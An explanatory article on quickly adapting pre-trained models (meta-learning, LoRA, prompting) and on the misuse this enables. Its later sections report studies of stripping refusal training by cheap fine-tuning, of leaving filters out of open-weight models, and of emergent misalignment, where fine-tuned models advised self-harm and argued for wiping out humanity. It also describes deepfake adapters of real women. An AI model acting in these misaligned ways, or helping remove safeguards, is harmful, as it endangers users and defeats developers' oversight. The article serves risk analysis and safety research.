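# Misuse of quickly adapted pre-trained models, and safeguards on their release

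## What are pre-trained models, and how can they be adapted quickly?

A pre-trained model (also called a base model or foundation model) is a machine-learning model trained on a large and varied body of data so that other people can fit it to particular tasks. Language models that write text and code are the best-known kind. Others handle images, voices or biological sequences. Adaptation is any method of fitting such a model to a new task, class of object or way of behaving. It usually takes far less data and computing power than the original training, so a hospital or a small firm can use a model it could not have built itself.

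People with harmful aims get the same saving. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents and of someone turning a drug-discovery model towards chemical weapons. Models that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are usually called dual-use. Whether a safeguard survives adaptation depends a good deal on how the model is adapted and who holds it.

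### Pre-training, weights and access

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pre-training sets these weights. A language model is pre-trained to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough text, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming idioms and much else, because all of these help with prediction. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Today's leading language models have a trillion or more and are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

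Most of what looks like quick learning during adaptation comes from pre-training, so someone who adapts a model with five photographs is also relying on a great many images that somebody else collected. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured the effect of pre-training on three image classifier designs across eight datasets. They gave each classifier only a few labelled examples of the classes it had to tell apart. Pre-training on other classes from the same kind of image raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points compared with no pre-training. Pre-training on labelled images from a different domain raised it by 23.75 points.

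Developers give access to a model either by running it themselves or by publishing its weights. When the developer runs the model, users send requests through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw such a closed model and can see who is using it for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. Anyone can download an open-weight model, pass it on and, with enough computing power, run or change it, and the developer cannot recall it. A leak has the same effect as a release. Henderson and colleagues note that Meta gave the weights of its Llama model only to applicants it had vetted, but copies were soon circulating on file-sharing services. Hosted fine-tuning is a middle arrangement in which the provider trains the model further on a customer's data and keeps the weights.

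### Gradient-based meta-learning

The simplest way to adapt a pre-trained model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on new data. This tends to fail with only a handful of examples, because a network with many weights can memorise five pictures without learning anything that helps it classify a sixth. Few-shot learning is the study of better ways to learn a new class or task from a few examples. Researchers usually test it by giving a model one or five labelled examples of each of, say, five classes, then having it sort new items into those classes.

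For some years, meta-learning was the main way to adapt models quickly. It treats whole tasks as training examples. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes two phases. In the first, called meta-training, the algorithm uses many tasks to tune the model to perform well after seeing a little data from each. In the second, the model adapts to a new task.

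The best-known version is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. It has an inner loop and an outer loop. Write θ for the model's starting weights and Lᵢ for its loss on task i, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient ∇Lᵢ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it makes the model better at that task. The inner loop does this once, or a few times, using the few examples available:

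θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The result θᵢ′ is a copy of the model fitted to task i, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then tests each fitted copy on fresh examples from its own task, adds up the losses, and moves the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here β is a second step size, and the gradient with respect to θ measures how the losses after adaptation would change if the starting point were slightly different. The algorithm therefore optimizes θ to perform well after one small step on a new task, rather than to be good at any particular task already. Finn and colleagues describe this as training the model to be easy to fine-tune. Computing the outer gradient exactly means differentiating through the inner one, which requires second derivatives. Leaving those out barely reduced accuracy in their image tests (from 48.70% to 48.07%) and made the network computation about a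 third faster.

A toy experiment in the same paper shows why a network's starting point matters. Each task was to reproduce a sine wave, and the waves differed in height and in where they began. After meta-training, a small network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when the points all lay in one half of the range, the network filled in the other half, so it had learned that the waves repeat. Finn and colleagues also trained a network on all the waves in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it on the same few points, but it failed to fit the new wave. The waves have different values at any given position, so training on all of them at once produced a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

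MAML's gains on real images were solid but uneven. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, it distinguished five unfamiliar characters with 98.7% accuracy after one example of each. On miniImageNet, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 48.7% with one example per class and 63.1% with five. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 28.9% and 49.8%, and guessing among five classes would give 20%. Finn later helped to adapt the same double loop for the opposite purpose, making a model harder to adapt to harmful tasks.

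### Classification by class averages

A second approach changes no weights at all when a new class arrives. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, train a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space, in such a way that pictures of the same class land near each other. To represent a class, they average the points of its few examples, and they call this average the prototype. A new picture goes to the class with the nearest prototype. For a probability they use the squared distance dₖ from the new point to each prototype k:

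p(k) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the examples of class A land at (1, 0) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 0), and those of class B land at (0, 2) and (0, 4), which average to (0, 3). A new picture lands at (2, 1). Its squared distance to A's average is 0² + 1² = 1, and to B's it is 2² + 2² = 8. The probability of class A is then exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−8)), or about 0.999.

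Adding a class C, with examples at (5, 5) and (7, 5), only requires computing their average, (6, 5). The network and the averages for A and B don't change. A picture that lands at (6, 4) has squared distance 1 to C, 32 to A and 37 to B, so the method assigns it to C with near certainty. In face recognition, a standard use of few-shot learning, each class is a person. Enrolling a new person takes a few photographs and one average, which any office computer can calculate.

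The method is simpler than MAML and did at least as well on the same kinds of test. Snell and colleagues report 98.8% accuracy on Omniglot with five characters and one example of each. On miniImageNet, they report 49.4% with one example per class and 68.2% with five.

These figures overstate how well both methods work, though, because each benchmark draws its practice and test classes from the same collection, so the network has already seen closely related material. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues put the resulting bias at 9.66 percentage points on average. In their one-example test on Omniglot, accuracy was 62.3% after pre-training on other Omniglot characters and averaged 43.4% after pre-training on images from elsewhere. In a harder test with twenty characters and five examples each, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on the outside source, and the best outside source beat pre-training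 on Omniglot itself (61.7%). Quick adaptation works best when the earlier training covered something similar, whether the use is harmful or harmless.

### In-context learning

Large language models made possible a third way to adapt a model, which needs no further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples of the task in the prompt. For translation, the user writes a short instruction, several English sentences with their French translations, and then a new English sentence, and the model continues the pattern. Typically 10 to 100 examples fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The adaptation happens while the model reads the prompt and doesn't carry over to the next conversation, because the model's weights don't change.

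Brown and colleagues describe this as meta-learning. Pre-training is the outer loop, in which the model acquires a broad set of skills, and reading the prompt is the inner loop. They leave open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a task it has seen before. For the user, the effect is much the same. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. These scores matched or beat those of the best models that others had fine-tuned to answer without looking anything up. At that time, fine-tuning a model for a task usually took thousands of labelled examples or more.

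GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of logical inference and reading comprehension no matter how many examples it was given, and it did worse than fine-tuned systems on most tasks. But examples helped larger models more, across sizes from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and models have grown a great deal since 2020.

Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a provider that offers hosted fine-tuning. In-context learning requires only the ability to send text, so it works through an ordinary chat website or programming interface. Fine-tuning also produces a new version of the model, which somebody can store, test and track, while in-context learning leaves nothing behind to inspect. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) stresses this difference because people use "few-shot" for both training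 on a few examples and prompting with them.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning still gives the deeper and more lasting change, but large models used to be hard to fine-tune because of their size. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model, which for GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a way to train and store only a small add-on.

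Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers (matrices). LoRA leaves such a table, W₀, untouched and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

The correction has the same height and width as W₀, but it is the product of a tall matrix B with only r columns and a wide matrix A with only r rows, where r, the rank, is small. Multiplying a column by a row fills a whole table. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a table with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), where the second row is twice the first. A low-rank correction can therefore change every entry of W₀, but only in repetitive patterns like this one. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first and gradually moves away from it during training.

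In a mid-sized language model with a width of 4,096, a 4,096 × 4,096 table holds 16,777,216 numbers. With rank 8, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096) together hold 65,536, about 0.4% of the full table. In general, their combined count is the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and outputs, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. The full table grows with the product of inputs and outputs, so the fraction needed shrinks as models get larger.

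For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of table and cut the stored result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A user still needs the original model, but storing it with a hundred adaptations takes 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. Adding BA into W₀ lets the adapted model run as fast as the original, and a user can later subtract BA and add a different one. On their tests, the adapted models did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, and sometimes better.

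Hu and colleagues suspected that so small a correction is enough because the change a model needs for a new task is itself simple, however complicated the model. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was often sufficient in tables whose full rank is 12,288. Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA on newer open-weight models, with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the add-on could store. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries a problem and gets only a score in return, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that the scores carry little information for the add-on to store. If each attempt yields one bit, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million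 numbers to store them in. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the tables that handle attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, but Thinking Machines Lab got clearly better results by adapting the other layers too.

The technique is now routine. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to a widely used software library for training open-weight models, puts the computation required at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* recommends ranks of 8 to 16 for small jobs and 64 or 128 for large ones, and describes the resulting files as tens of megabytes.

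### What people use now

Few people now meta-learn a model from scratch. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift towards fine-tuning foundation models. It places the training of foundation models outside meta-learning proper because ordinary pre-training, unlike MAML's outer loop, never checks how well the model performs after adaptation. Brown and colleagues used "meta-learning" more loosely. Either way, scale now supplies much of the adaptability that MAML was built to produce. Afdideh and colleagues judge formal few-shot training redundant for large language models when the aim is only to pick up a task from a few examples, because prompting is enough.

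The idea behind prototypical networks has lasted better. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reviews methods for models that link images with text. One method needs no training. It stores the few examples and compares each new image with them, using features from the pre-trained model. Others learn a better text prompt by gradient descent and leave the image side of the model unchanged.

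Businesses mostly adapt models by prompting them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Of the deployed systems, 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights. In 20 detailed case studies, 17 teams used closed models, and the other three had particular reasons for using open ones, such as high running costs or data they were not allowed to share. The interviews and survey date from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the industry. They also sampled legitimate firms, which have little reason to want a model without safeguards. People who do want one have a further reason to prefer open weights, which a survey of such firms would hardly capture.

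### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers have three main ways to keep a pre-trained model from helping with harmful tasks. They can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training and remove the filters.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, typically by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests answered with refusals. The learned behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. But it comes from fine-tuning, usually on far less data than pre-training used, and further fine-tuning can undo it. The mathematics of LoRA is the same whatever the training examples contain. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states in a way that weakens its safeguards. A user who can only send the model ordinary requests cannot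 tamper with it, but can still look for a wording that gets past the refusals. Henderson and colleagues report that by 2023 people were already selling prompts for this purpose.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model or what comes out. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with one that by default replaced offensive pictures with a blank. A filter can be a serious barrier on a provider's service, because the provider runs it and the user has no access to the code. But users who download a model decide which programs to run, so they can easily leave the filter out, without any further training of the model. Filters are therefore the weakest of the three once the weights are public.

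The third safeguard, data filtering, removes material on, say, a class of pathogens before pre-training. If the model cannot piece the knowledge together from what remains, neither fine-tuning away its refusals nor deleting a filter will bring that knowledge out. Someone with the weights would have to add it, by further training or by pasting documents into the prompt, and would need to find the material and be able to tell whether it was right. How hard this is depends on how much has to be added. In image experiments by Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, a few examples helped much more when the earlier training had covered related material, which suggests that a real gap in the training data should make quick adaptation harder. However, these experiments used small classifiers, and a language model that lacks one topic has usually been trained on a great deal of text about related topics.

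## How does quick adaptation lower the cost of misuse?

Some of the earliest warnings about quick adaptation came from the researchers developing it. In a note on the wider effects of their 2019 work on meta-learning, Harrison and colleagues wrote that efficient face recognition "from a handful of images has clear negative implications for privacy". *Self-supervised Knowledge Distillation for Few-shot Learning* (2020) warns that authoritarian agencies could misuse such methods. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) presents a way to train image models with fewer labels, and says it could help doctors and farmers but could also become part of a harmful surveillance system. *FunFace* (2026), which presents a method for recognising faces in poor-quality pictures, acknowledges the same risk. Henderson and colleagues warned that someone could adapt an object-recognition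 model so that shop-bought drones seek out chosen targets.

Most of these warnings are only a sentence or two long, and they don't estimate how much quick adaptation lowers the cost of misuse. The reduction depends on what the misuser wants the model to do. They may want it to recognize something new, such as a particular face or voice, to give answers that refusal training blocks, or to learn a harmful skill.

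### Teaching a model a new class

In face recognition, quick adaptation mainly reduces the amount of labelled data needed. A few photographs are enough to enrol a new face, and the operator needs no knowledge of machine learning. Some face recognition already works after a single exposure to a face, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Challenges and Opportunities of Few-Shot Learning* (2025). An earlier survey, *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (2019), recommends few-shot learning where privacy, safety or ethics make examples hard to get. Learning from so few examples helps research on rare diseases, but it also weakens the protection people get from keeping nearly all pictures of themselves off the internet.

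The operator of a quickly adapted face recogniser still needs a photograph with a name attached, camera footage to search, someone to check the matches, and some way to act on them. If the system wrongly flags one face in a thousand (an invented rate), a camera that records 50,000 people a day produces about 50 false alarms. A stalker with one photograph may have a working recogniser but no cameras to run it on, whereas a police force with cameras across a city already has nearly everything else it needs. Quick adaptation therefore gives the most help to organisations that already have the other resources.

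A quickly adapted model provides only part of what a drone attack or voice fraud requires. An attacker with a cheap target recogniser still needs an aircraft, an explosive and the target's location. Someone who clones a voice for fraud needs a recording, a phone number, a believable story and a way to collect the money, but practised fraudsters already have most of these.

### Weakening a model's safeguards

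Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing is usually the cheapest kind of misuse, because the model already has the ability to do what is asked. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's hosted service for less than $0.20. When they tested it on 330 harmful requests, the share of answers that an automated judge put in the most harmful category rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.0% with 100. Both models are long out of date. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing so that it could tighten the service's safeguards.

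Few people now need to fine-tune a model themselves to remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who downloads one of these pays nothing for data or training and only needs to know how to run a model.

Weakening a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge, however. What the model learned earlier still limits its answers, and the user has to judge whether they are right. How much this matters depends on the crime. A fraudster who wants a thousand persuasive emails can read one and tell whether it is good enough. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical can't check the answer as easily, and still has to get the ingredients and do the work without being injured or arrested.

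### Adding a harmful skill

Adding a skill that the model lacks takes the most money and effort. Pre-training still saves a great deal, because the model already has the grammar, chemistry or programming that the skill builds on, and the misuser only has to add the rest. But someone has to supply examples of the harmful task done correctly. These may be secret or dangerous to hold, and choosing good ones takes an expert. Computing costs also grow with the amount of new material, because a small low-rank adapter can hold only a limited amount.

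Henderson and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery model adapted to design neurotoxins. The model could propose molecules, which would replace some of a chemist's design work, but it would not supply precursors, a laboratory or the skill to make the compound. A programmer, by contrast, can test malicious software on an ordinary computer within minutes and needs no special equipment to use it. Quick adaptation therefore saves a larger share of the money and effort needed for computer crime than for chemical or biological misuse.

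### Measuring the saving

Henderson and colleagues propose two measures, one for data and one for computing power. Both compare a pre-trained model, with weights θ, to a network of the same design whose weights are still random, θʳ. The first, the few-shot performance improvement, fixes the number of examples n and asks how much better the pre-trained model does:

data gain at n = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

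Here Dₙ is a set of n examples, f is one way of adapting the model, such as fine-tuning with particular settings, and M is the score on the task. The maximum means that the misuser tries as many ways as the budget allows and keeps the best. The second measure fixes a level of performance p and asks how much computation the pre-trained model saves in reaching it, where C is the computation needed:

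compute saving at p = C(θʳ, p) − C(θ, p)

Suppose a government wants a classifier that picks out posts by supporters of a banned movement (all the numbers here are invented). With 20 labelled posts, a pre-trained model reaches 85% accuracy and a network trained from scratch reaches 55%, a gap of 30 percentage points. With 2,000 posts, they reach 92% and 84%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points. If the network trained from scratch takes 40 hours on one processor to reach 84% and the pre-trained model takes one hour, using the pre-trained model saves 39 hours. The pre-trained model therefore gives a government with only 20 labelled posts a usable classifier that it could not otherwise have built. If the government has 2,000 posts, it mostly saves time.

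The gain also depends on how hard the task is, because some harmful tasks need little data even without a pre-trained model. Henderson and colleagues wanted to test their measures, and a method for blocking harmful adaptation, on a classifier that guesses a person's gender from a short biography. They found that a randomly initialized network could pass 90% accuracy with only 10 examples. This left a pre-trained model little to add, so they replaced the pronouns with neutral ones to make the task hard enough.

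Neither formula has a term for expertise. Taking the maximum assumes that the misuser finds the best method possible within the budget. A beginner would do worse with the same data and hardware, so ready-made software and instructions can make misuse easier even when both measures stay the same.

### The right baseline

Almost anyone who wanted to misuse a model but couldn't get it would download a different one rather than train one from random weights. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of access controls that malicious users can turn to an equally capable model if one is openly available.

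Replacing θʳ in the formula with the weights of the best alternative gives the gain from one more release. If another open model already reaches 83% on the same 20 posts, the new one adds 2 points instead of 30. The 30 points measure how much pre-training in general has helped this government. A developer deciding whether to publish needs the 2-point figure, which is a simple case of marginal risk.

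The capability a release adds beyond existing alternatives is not always small. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a developer that published the weights of a leading closed model would give misusers something well beyond what they already have. Small additions also accumulate. If ten developers each release a model that adds 2 points over the last, the total is 20 points, though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor.

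A random network can't answer questions, so it isn't a useful baseline for measuring what a misuser gains by weakening a model's safeguards. The sensible baseline is a model whose refusals someone else has already removed, together with search engines and textbooks. If a new model can provide no more information than those sources, removing its refusals gives a misuser little extra help.

### Why fine-tuning weakens refusal

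Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. They suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might conflict with training them to be harmless.

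Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusal in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 low-rank runs on the seven main models. Training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusal, but mathematics raised the share of harmful requests answered by 23 to 35 percentage points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

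Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' runs, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in that model after training on the same mathematics problems. Differences in training settings may explain the disagreement. Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated runs, changing only the random starting conditions, the rates differed by up to 26 points. A customer or provider can't tell from a dataset's topic whether it is safe to train on, and has to test the resulting model.

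One explanation is that refusal training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore appear safe just by learning to open with a refusal. They also found that safety-trained models differed from the original versions mainly in the first few tokens of their answers.

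This also explains why the damage happens so quickly. A safety-trained model gives a very low probability to any opening that complies with a harmful request, so training on such openings produces the largest errors, and therefore the largest corrections, on the first tokens. In one test, six weight updates on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data probably have a similar but weaker effect, because they also train the model to start answering straight away.

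Forgetting is a poor explanation for the weakened refusals. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 models. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. The information was still there but had less influence on the answer, though they caution that a probe can show what a model's states contain but not what the model uses.

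Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view by another method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After training on 100 harmless examples, some models that had refused nearly all harmful requests gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of them, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. The damage was about the same whether the examples were random or were those that conflicted most, or least, with safety training. Guo and colleagues traced it to the last layers of the network, where the model turns its internal states into words. Training on a few safety examples restored refusal.

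Refusal is easy to remove because removing it leaves the rest of the model nearly intact. It is also easy to put back, and a company that offers hosted fine-tuning can do this by adding safety examples to the training data. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 23.0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safety examples, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples and 1.8% before fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights and wants a model without refusals has no reason to add safety examples.

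### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects, even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, using 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a vulnerable answer (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model told some users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers also trained one comparison model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Neither showed the effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026).

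The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions asked. The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on other subjects. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be a matter of models losing their tendency to refuse.

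Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model already contains something like a set of characters, learned in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow area strengthens a malicious one. They found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a related proposal, that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad in only one area. Researchers haven't settled on an explanation.

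The studies also disagree on which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in four large models, including one with 397 billion. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight smaller open-weight models on 13 datasets and saw no clear link with size. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Some of Ministral-3-14B's score may reflect lost ability. Their low-rank method left important parts of Qwen3.8-27B untouched, which may explain its low score.

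These results conflict less than they seem to. Schreiber and Goldstein's main tests used insecure code, and in Domingues and colleagues' smaller models insecure code also produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. The large shifts came from training on other data. Model size may matter when the training data is insecure code, and much less when it is plainly bad advice.

The known remedies are easy to apply but incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided it by stopping training early, which kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found none that clearly gave better alignment for the same fit to the training data, so early stopping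 probably works because the model learns slightly less of the task.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such remedies can hide the problem. After training on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in a format that resembled the training code. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not fully remove the effect either. Even the teaching dataset, which had looked harmless in the original study, produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the questions contained similar cues.

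Emergent misalignment is of little use to someone who wants help with a particular crime, because the misaligned model can give its own user dangerous advice. It is a bigger problem for developers who accidentally train on flawed data, and it could help someone who slips bad examples into another developer's dataset. Dubiński and colleagues still saw misalignment in response to certain cues even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

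### Do defenders gain as much?

Quick adaptation also makes good uses easier, as Henderson and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors can train a classifier for a rare disease from a few scans, and ecologists can identify rare animals from a few camera-trap pictures. Casper and colleagues add that open weights let independent researchers study the safety of models close to the leading ones. One objection is therefore that misusers gain no advantage if adaptation becomes easier for everyone.

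Quick adaptation is most likely to help defenders as much as attackers when both do much the same task at the same speed. When a new kind of spam appears, a mail provider can adapt its filter from a few examples about as easily as the spammer adapted the message. The provider also sees far more mail, so it may have an advantage.

Access to the same tool as the attacker doesn't protect a victim who has no use for it. A dissident gains nothing from being able to recognise police officers' faces if the police have the cameras and the power of arrest. A cheaper tumour classifier does a great deal of good, but it doesn't protect the dissident either. Such benefits count towards the overall case for releasing a model, but they don't cancel the harm to a particular person.

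Quicker adaptation helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws sooner, but it doesn't make repairs quicker to install. An attacker who finds a flaw with an adapted model can exploit it the same day, while a hospital may take months to install the repair, even if its supplier found the flaw with the same model.

The benefits are also less evenly shared when the adaptation removes refusals. Some legitimate users want this, including safety researchers and people whose ordinary work keeps triggering needless refusals. But most doctors, ecologists and mail providers can work with the refusals in place, so a safeguard that made refusals harder to remove would hardly affect them, provided it didn't hinder other kinds of fine-tuning.

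## What harm from adapted models has been documented?

Fake sexual images of women and girls are the best-documented harm from adapted models. Researchers have counted the tools, charities have identified victims, and the files often show that someone fine-tuned a model on a particular person. The evidence is weaker for cloned voices and criminal language models. Investigators can often show that somebody used AI, but not whose model it was or whether anyone had adapted it. Nearly all the public evidence on few-shot recognition of military targets comes from research papers.

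An incident, such as a fraud or a fake nude shared at a school, proves that somebody was harmed, but seldom reveals which model the culprit used. The download count of a tool gives a rough idea of demand, but doesn't show what people made with it. A laboratory demonstration proves that something is possible under conditions the researchers chose, which may differ greatly from those outside the lab.

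### Sexual images of adults

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied the tools used to make deepfakes rather than the pictures themselves. The researchers first collected the details of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share adapted image generators. A first look showed that almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a particular person. By the end of 2024, there were 34,439 models with the tag, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times in just over two years. Uploaders had labelled 80% of them as low-rank adapters.

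The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a general model-hosting site, for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image generators. They excluded rarely downloaded models and copies of the originals, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to judge which were meant to depict a real person. About 2,000 were, and 96% of those depicted women. Of the hundred most downloaded models tagged "Celebrity", 97 depicted women and one depicted a man. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but the tag also covered people who were not really famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

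Such a model takes little data or computing power to make. Some of the most popular used about 200 pictures of the person, but many uploaders had needed only 20. One video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a home computer can have. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month in December. Money doesn't seem to be the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips to the makers of these models came to about $1,500 in total. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

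These counts are good evidence of supply and demand, but weaker evidence of sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, so they had to rely on indirect evidence. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models and "nude" on only 0.2%, though 14 of the top hundred depicted performers in adult films. Some uploaders probably left sexual terms out of their descriptions to comply with the rules. Download counts also don't reliably indicate the number of users or victims, since one person can download many models and each model can produce any number of pictures.

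Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but it removed only some of the models reported to it in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a 2025 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer.

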